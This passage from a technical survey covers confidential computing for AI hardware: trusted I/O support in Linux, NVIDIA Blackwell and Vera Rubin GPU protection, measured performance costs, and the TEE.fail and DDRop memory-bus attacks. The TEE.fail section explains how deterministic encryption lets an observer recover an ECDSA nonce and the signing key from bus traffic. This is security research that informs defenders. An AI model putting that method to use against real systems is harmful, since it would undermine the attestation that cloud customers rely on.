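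Kardashevskiy (2026), in another *PCI/TSM* series, proposed AMD's code for the second phase. It lets a VM lock a device and accept it, after which Linux stops forcing that device's data through a bounce buffer. But the certificates and measurements for checking the device's identity and firmware come only in phase 4, so a VM with the phase 2 code alone could accept a device without using them. A separate patch for the VM's side, also titled *PCI/TSM*, would have the kernel collect this evidence and leave the decision to accept a device to an ordinary program that follows the customer's policy, but the patch itself implements only locking and accepting.

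Progress after that was slow. Xu submitted Intel's link-encryption code in March 2026 and called its target, Linux 7.1, "quite aggressive". Tng (2026) was still commenting on that version of the code in *coco/tdx-host* on 4 July. The core file for trusted I/O in that summer's fifth release candidate of Linux 7.2 had not changed since November 2025. It had working operations for the host's link encryption but only placeholders for the VM's side.

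Cloud providers can run modified kernels, so the official version of Linux doesn't show whether anyone uses trusted I/O in production. The vendors' announcements don't show that anyone does, either. When Intel announced the hardware, it expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025, according to AnandP's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*. Microsoft planned to use TDX Connect in future Azure VMs but described the work as in early development. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel still planned to add TDX Connect and had given no dates.

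NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, have the hardware for trusted I/O. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU must also support it, and that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must pass IDE traffic through. But the Blackwell driver that NVIDIA released in August 2025 used a bounce buffer. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* still listed reduced bandwidth between CPU and GPU as a drawback of confidential mode. This is consistent with continued use of bounce buffers but doesn't prove it.

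Google Cloud offers confidential VMs that combine fifth-generation EPYC processors with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and encrypt the data that travels between them. Both chips have hardware for trusted I/O, but data sent through a bounce buffer is also encrypted, so the VMs could be using either method.

Google's TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026, is the closest thing to a commercial launch. It pairs Google's AI accelerators with AMD EPYC 9005 processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's hardware checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Google has not published key details of the design, and its schedule for qualifying the system runs into 2027. When it announced the system, Google still stated in its documentation that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential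 VMs.

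## NVIDIA Blackwell and Vera Rubin: protection across many GPUs

Trusted I/O protects the path between a CPU and a GPU. Large AI models do not fit on one GPU, so they also depend on the paths between GPUs. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill five of them.

Developers often split every layer of such a model across the GPUs. A layer multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. These numbers are activations, the intermediate results that the model computes from the prompt. With two GPUs, each holds half the rows of the matrix:

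$$y_1 = W_1 x \;\text{ on GPU 1}, \qquad y_2 = W_2 x \;\text{ on GPU 2}$$

The next layer needs both halves, so the GPUs swap them over NVLink at every layer. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte activations per layer for each fragment of text would produce 16 KB per fragment at each layer and 1.3 MB over all the layers. A prompt of 1,000 fragments would then produce about 1.3 GB of activations.

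Someone who records this traffic and has a copy of the weights may be able to reconstruct the prompt. After each swap, every GPU in the group holds the complete activations, so one unprotected GPU is enough to expose them.

A confidential VM can use one H100 GPU, or all eight in a server using Protected PCIe mode, which leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. With Blackwell, the next generation, it can use eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink traffic.

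### NVLink encryption in hardware

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a confidential VM can use up to eight Blackwell GPUs and that the GPUs encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. Under NVIDIA's 2023 plan for the H100, traffic between GPUs would have passed through copy engines and bounce buffers in unprotected GPU memory.

According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell's NVLink has its own cryptography hardware, which encrypts and decrypts at or near the full speed of the link. The detour through unprotected memory should therefore no longer be necessary.

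Because Blackwell encrypts the links, someone with physical access to the server who managed to tap them would get only ciphertext, whereas an H100 server in Protected PCIe mode would expose plaintext.

The user had also asked for detailed documentation, but the reply did not point to any. Neither the thread nor the white paper explains how the GPUs agree on keys for NVLink, or whether the NVSwitch chips decrypt the data they forward. If they do, customers have to trust the switches' firmware as much as the GPUs' firmware.

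Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys on every path in and out. That cannot be true of Protected PCIe, so their statement is weak evidence of how NVLink works on Blackwell. They also list replayed messages among the threats NVIDIA defends against, but explain the defence only for traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

### How many GPUs one confidential VM can hold

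NVIDIA's documents clearly describe support for one or eight Blackwell GPUs in a confidential VM. They are less clear about sizes in between, such as two or four, though the phrase "up to eight" suggests that these are also possible.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* gives the most specific rules, which cover confidential containers. A container is a packaged application. In this setup, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, starts each group of containers in its own confidential VM. NVIDIA lists the B200, its main Blackwell GPU for eight-GPU servers, for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, but the operator must switch every GPU on the server to confidential mode and assign all of them to one VM.

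A server with eight B200s therefore cannot host two groups of four in this arrangement, and a customer whose model needs only two GPUs would have to take the whole server. The container rules are stricter than those of the underlying driver. Since August 2025, the driver has let operators split a server of H100s into several confidential VMs with one GPU each.

NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition only for single-GPU use, so it suits models small enough to fit on one card.

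### From announcement to working driver

NVIDIA documented Blackwell's multi-GPU protection before customers could use it. It updated its white paper on 14 August 2025 to describe eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM. In the release notes for that month's driver, version 580, NVIDIA declared the B200 ready for general use in confidential mode and added the RTX PRO 6000, but allowed only one GPU per VM, a limit it called temporary.

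That driver also could not replace the encryption keys of a Blackwell GPU during a session, as it could for a single H100.

One user in the forum thread assigned eight GPUs to a confidential VM and found that NVLink did not appear. The reply was that support for the B200 would come in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

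In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it had B200 systems with encrypted NVLink in production, using Intel TDX for the confidential VM. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, attests both the CPU and the GPUs. Corvex sells this service, but its press release and the forum report together are reasonable evidence that the eight-GPU mode works outside NVIDIA's laboratories.

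There is less evidence for the B300, a later Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA said in a July 2026 post that the B200 and B300 both support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption, but the list of platforms for confidential containers includes the B200 and not the B300.

According to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), Google offered confidential VMs with the RTX PRO 6000 as a preview in April 2026. They became generally available that October, 14 months after the card got a driver.

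For all these GPUs, NVIDIA's attestation service can check the GPU's report and the measurements of the CPU's confidential VM together. In its July post, NVIDIA describes this check as typically a one-time event at startup, but its release notes recommend attesting regularly. Regular attestation is safer for a VM that runs for months, because a later check can catch a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked since the VM started.

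### Vera Rubin NVL72: a rack as one trusted environment

Some workloads need more than eight GPUs, and encrypted NVLink does not protect data that leaves the server. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends NVLink across a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs. According to The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026), these sit in 18 compute trays, connected through nine trays of NVLink switches. Each compute tray therefore holds four GPUs and two CPUs. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 TB per second with the others.

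NVIDIA's confidential computing page describes the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects as a single security domain, which protects the GPUs' execution, memory and registers. VentureBeat calls the system the first platform to provide rack-scale confidential computing and reports that it encrypts every bus in the domain, including the NVLink fabric.

Link encryption is more important in a Vera Rubin rack than in an H100 server because of the physical layout. An attacker would probably have to modify a circuit board to tap NVLink in an H100 server. The Vera Rubin rack has about 5,000 copper cables, more than two miles in total, which may give someone with access to the rack more places to attach a probe.

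Customers have to trust fewer companies with a Vera Rubin rack than with a B200 server, but a mistake by NVIDIA could affect every part of the system. In a B200 server, an Intel or AMD processor isolates the confidential VM, and NVIDIA protects the GPUs. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes the CPUs, the GPUs and NVLink-C2C, the link that joins them.

The driver runs on the CPU and its keys are held there, so the CPU needs protection as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing page does not explain how the Vera CPU keeps the host out of the customer's memory. NVIDIA's general description of a unified domain also omits three details that a customer would want when comparing Vera with the Intel and AMD designs: whether the host can read ciphertext, whether the memory encryption is deterministic, and whether an attacker on the memory bus could restore old data.

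The same page promises hardware-rooted attestation for the Vera Rubin platform but doesn't describe how a customer would check a whole rack. If NVIDIA follows its Protected PCIe approach, the verifier would have to examine 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, the switches in nine trays and the connections between them.

Besides a valid report from each device, the customer needs evidence that the devices in the reports are the ones connected to one another. Without it, a dishonest operator might present a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere while an unprotected one handled the customer's data. Replacing one GPU among 72 could be enough to expose that data, since the GPUs that share a layer all receive its activations.

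Protection may need to cover more GPUs. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA plans to join eight racks of a later chip, Rubin Ultra, into one NVLink domain of 576 GPUs.

NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in NVL8 systems, which have eight GPUs and x86 processors instead of Vera CPUs. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, lists two Intel Xeon 6776P processors for NVIDIA's own version, the DGX Rubin NVL8. These systems are much like a B200 server, with another company's CPU that can run confidential VMs.

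### Confidential Bare Metal: removing the virtual machine

NVIDIA offers confidential computing in three forms: confidential VMs, confidential containers and Confidential Bare Metal. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor from the provider. NVIDIA aims Confidential Bare Metal at AI labs and other model owners who want to run their models on dedicated machines in other companies' buildings. The model owners operate and verify the machines themselves, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary.

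The bare-metal customer therefore has no hostile hypervisor that could schedule their work, manage their page tables or pause their software after every instruction. Many attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP rely on those abilities.

The customer takes on work that the provider used to do. Super Protocol points out that tenants have to build and harden the host operating system and the entire software stack. A mistake there exposes the model just as a mistake inside a confidential VM would, and a complete server has more software to get wrong, including hardware drivers. AI labs with their own security teams may manage this, but it would be hard for a hospital.

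So the customer has to trust their own administrators and software, along with NVIDIA's chips and firmware. Whether they must also trust the server's other firmware is harder to judge. Without TDX or SEV-SNP, either something else has to keep the motherboard's firmware from accessing the customer's data, or attestation has to prove that the firmware is a version the customer accepts. The provider still physically controls the server, so the customer also needs proof that it started their image and not a modified copy.

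On Vera Rubin racks, the provider has its own processor, BlueField-4, inside the compute tray. According to NVIDIA's *Redefining Secure AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA BlueField Astra*, this processor controls all network traffic to and from the tray, and even a bare-metal tenant cannot see or change the network settings. This is meant to protect the provider and its other customers from the tenant, but it also lets the provider cut the tenant off and read anything the tenant sends unencrypted.

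IT-Online reports that Google's Vera Rubin clusters can have up to 80,000 GPUs at one site, which would fill more than 1,100 racks. The NVLink domain of an NVL72 ends at the rack, so a large training run spread over several racks sends the model's activations across a network that the provider manages. The customer has to encrypt that traffic separately and also needs assurance that BlueField cannot reach the server's main memory.

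According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 and at the same time extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and Rubin NVL8 systems. Cohere, which develops language models, plans to add the bare-metal option to its Model Vault service. NVIDIA's own page confirms that Confidential Bare Metal exists but does not link it to Grace Blackwell racks, so that claim relies on second-hand reports.

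If the reports are right, a plausible reason for starting with bare metal is that the confidential VMs NVIDIA supports for Blackwell need Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and the NVIDIA Grace CPU in these racks has neither.

### Shipped hardware and usable protection

Vera Rubin racks were running for customers in autumn 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026), the first customer for Google's A5X instances, which use the NVL72, was Ineffable Intelligence, a London reinforcement learning company. Google scheduled general availability for November. In the October announcements, confidential mode on these racks was still only planned.

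| Product | GPUs in one trusted environment | Traffic between GPUs | Confidential mode in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe mode | Plaintext | Available |
| B200 | 1 or 8 | Encrypted | Available; eight GPUs with the 590 driver |
| B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Supported according to NVIDIA; not on its container list |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 1 | None | Available, including on Google Cloud |
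| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 (Grace Blackwell) | Up to a full rack | Not specified | Reported for bare metal; Google plans to offer it |
| HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, in CoreWeave's plans | Announced |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Announced; the racks themselves have shipped |

Google's first rack-scale confidential computing offering may not use Rubin GPUs. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* gives the A4X Max, a bare-metal instance with GB300 NVL72 hardware, as its example of where Google will offer rack-scale confidential computing. Super Protocol's list, dated 21 October 2026, still marked both the Grace Blackwell racks and the Rubin systems as "expected", but NVIDIA's own page includes Rubin among its supported platforms.

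The cloud company CoreWeave expected to receive HGX Rubin NVL8 systems in the last quarter of 2026. It says it intends to extend confidential computing to them, starting with selected bare-metal environments and adding Kubernetes later. In the same announcement, it introduced a control that lets its staff into a customer's servers only with the customer's approval. Because the approval system belongs to CoreWeave, a customer who doubts the company's honesty gains little from it until the hardware protection arrives.

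## What confidential mode costs in speed

In published measurements, language models running in confidential mode show anything from no detectable slowdown to a loss of more than half their throughput, measured in tokens (fragments of text) per second. The hardware explains only part of that range. Much of the rest comes from the software that serves the models, because its developers assumed that the CPU and GPU could exchange small messages quickly and in the background.

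The most detailed measurements on Blackwell come from Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference (running a trained model inside a TEE) and so benefits if the reported slowdown is small. On one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs, they ran each test in an ordinary VM and again in a TDX confidential VM with the GPUs in confidential mode, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. Their results include the combined slowdown from TDX and confidential mode, but not the slowdown from using a VM.

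The testers also restarted the system between runs, because an earlier test could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next one. An early run without a restart showed a 16% slowdown on a workload that actually slowed by 2%.

### Why calculation costs almost nothing

Data is unencrypted inside the GPU's protected memory, so the arithmetic circuits do the same work whether confidential mode is on or off. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a B300 for the company Phala. In confidential mode, matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A test of memory access was 9% slower, so work that depends heavily on memory speed may also slow down.

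Khan and colleagues found that confidential mode doesn't increase power use either. It reserves about 700 MB of a B200's memory, which matters little on a GPU with 183 GB of usable space. The slowdowns they measured came from communication between the CPU and a GPU or among the GPUs.

### About 12 microseconds per submission

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. Each pass through the model, called a step, adds one token to every request in the batch, the group of requests that the GPU processes together. The CPU controls each step by sending the GPU pieces of work called submissions.

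Khan and colleagues timed a single submission with a small test program that used none of the usual AI software. The submission took 3.45 microseconds (µs) normally and 15.7 µs in confidential mode. Waiting for the GPU to report that it had finished took about 1.6 µs in both modes. They attribute the extra submission time to the encrypted command path and not to the encryption arithmetic, which used only 0.5% of the CPU's time while a model was generating text.

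If a step needs $n$ submissions and each takes $\delta$ longer, confidential mode adds $n\delta$ to the step. Khan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, using one B200 and the open-source serving program vLLM. With a batch of eight requests, the model produced 1,772 tokens per second in the ordinary VM, so each step took

$$\frac{8}{1772\ \text{per second}} \approx 4.51\ \text{ms}.$$

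In confidential mode it produced 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 ms. The difference is 2.28 ms. By their account, vLLM makes about 185 submissions per step, and at the unrounded figure of 12.25 µs this gives

$$185 \times 12.25\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.27\ \text{ms}.$$

The step takes 50% longer, which lowers throughput by a third.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Khan and colleagues also derive the count of 185 from the 2.28 ms, and elsewhere in the paper they attribute the same vLLM slowdown to a copying problem that a software patch can fix. Yin and Wang profiled vLLM on a B300 with a larger model and found that nearly all of the 1.56 seconds added by confidential mode came from 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, which took 1,389 µs each instead of 32 µs. Their tests ruled out submissions as the main cause. Both groups found a delay on each small message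 between CPU and GPU, but they disagree about which messages cause most of the slowdown.

### Larger batches and captured graphs

The delay per step hardly depends on the size of the batch, so it matters less when the GPU has more to calculate. If $T$ is the normal length of a step, the step becomes longer by the fraction

$$\frac{n\delta}{T}.$$

With a batch of eight, confidential mode adds 2.27 ms to a normal step of 4.51 ms, an overhead of 50%. With a batch large enough to stretch the normal step to 15 ms, the same delay would add 15%, which is about what Khan and colleagues project for a busy service.

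A faster GPU loses a larger share of its throughput, because it shortens $T$ but not the delay. Yin and Wang found that the same kind of workload lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. They had to use a newer version of vLLM on the B300, so the comparison is not exact.

Software can also reduce $n$. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with one command. Khan and colleagues built a simplified imitation of a language model with about 181 operations per step and ran it both ways:

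| How the CPU starts the work | Normal step | Step in confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| The whole step as one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The top row also shows that 12 µs is a minimum, since confidential mode added 3,714 µs to that step, or about 20 µs per operation. On a server with all eight GPUs assigned to one confidential VM, Khan and colleagues measured about 31 µs per submission. Tinfoil, another company that sells confidential inference, found that the added delay doubled when it moved from one Blackwell GPU to several. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), its staff say they don't know why.

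Real serving programs fall between the two rows of the table. vLLM records its work as graphs but breaks them at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another), so it still needs the 185 submissions.

### Traffic between GPUs

On four B200s with encrypted NVLink, Khan and colleagues measured bandwidth losses of about 11 to 12% when copy engines moved the data and 18% when the compute cores did. They report a 10% loss for two common exchange patterns, but their own figures give 16% and 13%.

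This slowdown depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging data. Larger batches don't reduce it, because they increase the amount of data along with the amount of calculation.

Confidential mode slows small transfers more. The median delay for a short write between GPUs rose from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. Verma and Drean suspect that the cause is work NVIDIA's closed firmware does for each exchange. Link encryption is probably not the main reason, because they measured a delay of 9 to 13 µs per exchange on Hopper GPUs, which send NVLink traffic in plaintext, and 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell.

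In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses the NVSwitch chips' ability to add up partial results from several GPUs as the data passes through. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's switches are outside the trust boundary and cannot work on plaintext, so the GPUs have to add the results themselves and exchange more data. Hopper's switches can still add the results because the customer trusts them.

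Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s over NVLink between two B300s in the same confidential VM, compared with about 11 GB/s between the CPU and one GPU.

### Results by workload

Khan and colleagues obtained these results on their B200 server:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Under 1% of throughput with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests |
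| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, same model and answers | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, training | Steps 11 to 13% longer, or 24% in one configuration |

The figures of 1.5%, 2.8% and 3.6% are the most reliable, because each is based on the medians of five runs per mode. Most of the others come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points.

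The gap between the two single-GPU rows overstates the patches' effect because the rows use different models. Each step of the 72-billion-parameter model takes longer to compute, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time. Even with the patches, the overhead was 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and long answers.

The 229-billion-parameter model, MiniMax-M2.7, loses more speed on short answers because the time lost processing the prompt is spread over less output. The GPUs process all the prompt's tokens at once and exchange data about every one of them at each layer. While generating the answer, they exchange data about only one new token per request at each step, and their speed is limited mostly by their own memory. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss fell from 14% for 256-token answers to 7% for 1,024-token answers.

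Splitting the model over fewer GPUs also reduces the traffic. On this workload, four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, and the loss from confidential mode was about half as large. The model activates only 6 billion of its parameters for each token, so the extra GPUs had little to calculate.

Longer prompts can increase or reduce the speed loss from confidential mode, depending on how the developer divides the model across GPUs. When Khan and colleagues split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers across pairs of GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token ones. For Qwen3.5-397B, they gave each GPU complete attention layers and divided other parts of the model, and the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range. Because the models differ, the trends are more informative than the exact percentages.

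In training, the GPUs exchange data constantly, and Khan and colleagues attribute the whole slowdown to that traffic. Their main range of 10 to 13% leaves out a run with 8-bit numbers, in which each step took 18.0 seconds, compared with 14.5 without confidential mode. The lower precision makes the calculation faster, so communication takes up more of the step.

Verma and Drean found larger losses. Throughput fell 21% in further training of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on eight B300s. It fell 30% with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less calculation per step but much of the same coordination between CPU and GPUs.

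### Software changes that recover the speed

The 34 to 39% loss on one GPU came from SGLang, another open-source serving program. SGLang normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. It can do this because it copies the latest tokens in the background. In confidential mode, the call that starts the copy doesn't return until the copy has finished, so SGLang has to wait and the GPU soon runs out of work. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and it drew 543 watts instead of 687.

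Giving the copy to a separate thread fixes this, because that thread can wait without holding up the rest of the program. Khan and colleagues report that this cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, the same speed as without confidential mode. They had to patch SGLang because the change was not yet standard in serving programs.

vLLM has the same problem, but operators can avoid much of it with a setting. Yin and Wang turned off the feature that overlaps one step with the next, and throughput on a B300 rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The normal figure was 4,522, so the setting recovered 57% of the loss. Moving the copy to another thread worked better under heavy load. Their summary says that this closed up to 92% of the gap, but the measurements show that vLLM reached 92% of its normal throughput, which closed about half the gap. They lost access to the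 B300 before they could repeat that test.

Other changes remove smaller costs:

- **Timers.** Some software times several versions of a GPU program and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode disables the usual timers because they could act as a side channel, which can lead the software to choose a slow version. NVIDIA replaced them with a clock on the GPU.
- **Graphs for prompts.** NVIDIA also extended SGLang's use of CUDA graphs to the stage that reads the prompt.
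- **Memory for transfers.** Programmers usually reserve "pinned" memory, which a GPU can read directly, to speed up copies. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode this path fell from 56 GB/s to between 4 and 11, while ordinary memory still managed 15.
- **Speculative decoding.** This technique has the model guess several tokens ahead and then check them, which adds messages between CPU and GPU. It raised Tinfoil's overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from between 21 and 26% to about 70%, so operators should test whether it still helps.

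A program that runs unchanged in confidential mode may therefore still need changes to keep most of its speed.

### Other measurements

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server in 2026 with a patched version of SGLang. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0 to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192. These figures agree fairly well with Confidential.ai's results, but both companies benefit from reporting a small slowdown, and both used software adapted to confidential mode.

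Researchers without a confidential inference service to sell have mostly studied Hopper GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) is a study from Anonym, a part of Mozilla, that used Google Cloud. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) used H100s rented from Microsoft Azure and was partly funded by Intel. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines a service that repeatedly swaps one model for another on a single H100.

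| Study | GPUs | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397-billion-parameter model, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several models, standard vLLM, heavy load | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | 30–48% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7-billion-parameter model | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 10–18% |
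| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8-billion-parameter model, short texts | 35–63% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of up to 21.1%, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report 45 to 70%, but both figures are how much faster the ordinary system was than the confidential one. In the table, they are converted to the loss relative to the ordinary system, to match the other rows.

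The differences between studies mostly fit the two costs that Khan and colleagues describe. Schambach and colleagues used a small model with only 128 input and 128 output tokens, so the GPU did little computation relative to the delays. The performance loss shrank as they increased the batch size. Verma and Drean's worst result came from a single request with a short prompt on eight GPUs.

The two H100 studies with steady workloads are harder to reconcile because they used different CPUs, models and loads, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went. In their tests, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, instead of about 40. Requests start to queue beyond that point, so an operator who tests only under light load could buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first, then adjusting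 it after tests with real traffic.

### Start-up, attestation and traffic between servers

Khan and colleagues did not measure how long a confidential VM takes to start, how long attestation takes, or what happens when a model runs on several servers. Other studies cover some of these questions.

Attestation appears to be quick. Schambach and colleagues timed it 100 times for a TDX VM with an H200, and it took 1.16 seconds on average. They ran the verifier on the same machine, stored Intel's certificates in advance and skipped some checks that their test hardware could not pass, so an ordinary deployment would probably take longer.

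Loading a model can take much longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which occupies 59 GB, with vLLM's default method. The encrypted link can carry that much data in about six seconds, so software caused most of the delay. They cut the time to 8.4 seconds by sending data through several CUDA contexts (separate sessions with the GPU) prepared in advance. In confidential mode, a single context gets only a fifth of the normal bandwidth, but several together reach 60 to 70%. Yin and Wang don't report the loading time without confidential mode, so their results don't show how much of the 287 seconds it adds. The swapping test by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues gives a better indication that frequent loading reduces performance.

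Traffic between servers is probably the largest unknown for the biggest models. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 GB/s for this route, compared with 40 GB/s for direct transfers. Encrypting the data on the network can slow it further.

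Operators of large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, which means sending several gigabytes of intermediate data between them for a long prompt. Khan and colleagues expect this to be harder in confidential mode but give no figures. Trusted I/O could restore direct transfers if both the GPU and the network card support it.

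## TEE.fail and DDRop: attacks on the memory bus

Intel and AMD left out the counters and freshness checks of the original SGX to keep server memory encryption fast and compact. Two attacks exploit this omission by placing an interposer between the processor and a memory module. TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, records the encrypted traffic and recovers secret keys from it. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, stops some of the traffic from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using old data. In both attacks, the attacker also controls the host's software, as the threat model for TEEs assumes.

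### How ciphertext can reveal a signing key

Deterministic encryption lets an observer see when a value returns to an address, even if the observer cannot decrypt anything. This is enough to break a digital signature, because signing software repeatedly picks values from a short list.

Intel's attestation keys use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). For each signature, the software draws a new secret number $k$ and multiplies a fixed point $P$ on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first computes a small table of multiples of $P$. It then cuts $k$ into digits of a few bits each and, for each digit, copies the matching table entry into a working variable. If $k$ is 39, which is 10 01 11 in binary, and each digit has two bits, the copies look like this (the ciphertexts are invented):

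| Digit of $k$ | Entry copied | What an observer of the bus sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2P$ | A9 |
| 1 | $P$ | 3C |
| 3 | $3P$ | F0 |

The table has only four entries, so only four ciphertexts can appear in the working variable. An observer with a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its entry can read off 2, 1, 3 and so recover $k$. The rest is arithmetic. A signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, which satisfy

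$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod q, \quad\text{so}\quad d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod q.$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the signed message, $q$ is a public constant of the curve, and $d$ is the private signing key. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can compute $d$ and sign any message.

Cryptographic programmers write "constant-time" code, which runs the same instructions and visits the same addresses whatever the secret is. This defends well against attacks like TDXRay, which track the addresses a program uses, but it doesn't help here because the observer compares the values that pass through one address.

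### TEE.fail: keys from fully updated machines

Earlier work had estimated that the equipment to observe a server's memory bus cost around $170,000. In a conference poster on TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report doing it for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment and what they describe as hobbyist-level skill. The price matters because companies that run TEEs on other people's machines had often dismissed such attacks as practical only in a laboratory.

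The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik, used cheap equipment that could watch only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 on a DDR5 server that uses TDX. But the host decides where each page goes in physical memory, so they could place the pages they wanted to observe on the channel they were watching.

On a fifth-generation Xeon, TEE.fail extracted the provisioning certification key. Intel's quoting enclave signs quotes with an attestation key, and another Intel enclave uses the provisioning certification key to vouch for that attestation key. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key. With the stolen key, the researchers could approve attestation keys they had made themselves and sign any SGX or TDX report, on any computer, without a TEE. The theft broke attestation for both systems because TDX relies on SGX for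 its quotes.

The server had the status "UpToDate" in Intel's attestation system, meaning it had no security updates outstanding, so a customer who rejects unpatched machines would have accepted it. Intel lists fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms the research covers. The longer 256-bit keys of Xeon 6 don't prevent the attack, because the attacker never tries to decrypt the memory.

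Better protection for Intel's own keys would not be enough. Secret, a blockchain network that runs confidential contracts inside SGX, shared one master key among all its validators (the computers that run the network). Chuang and colleagues extracted a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without using Intel's attestation keys. Intel's draft plan to give the TDX module a role in quoting would not have prevented this. The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, which uses TDX to keep its operators honest. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

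#### Ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5

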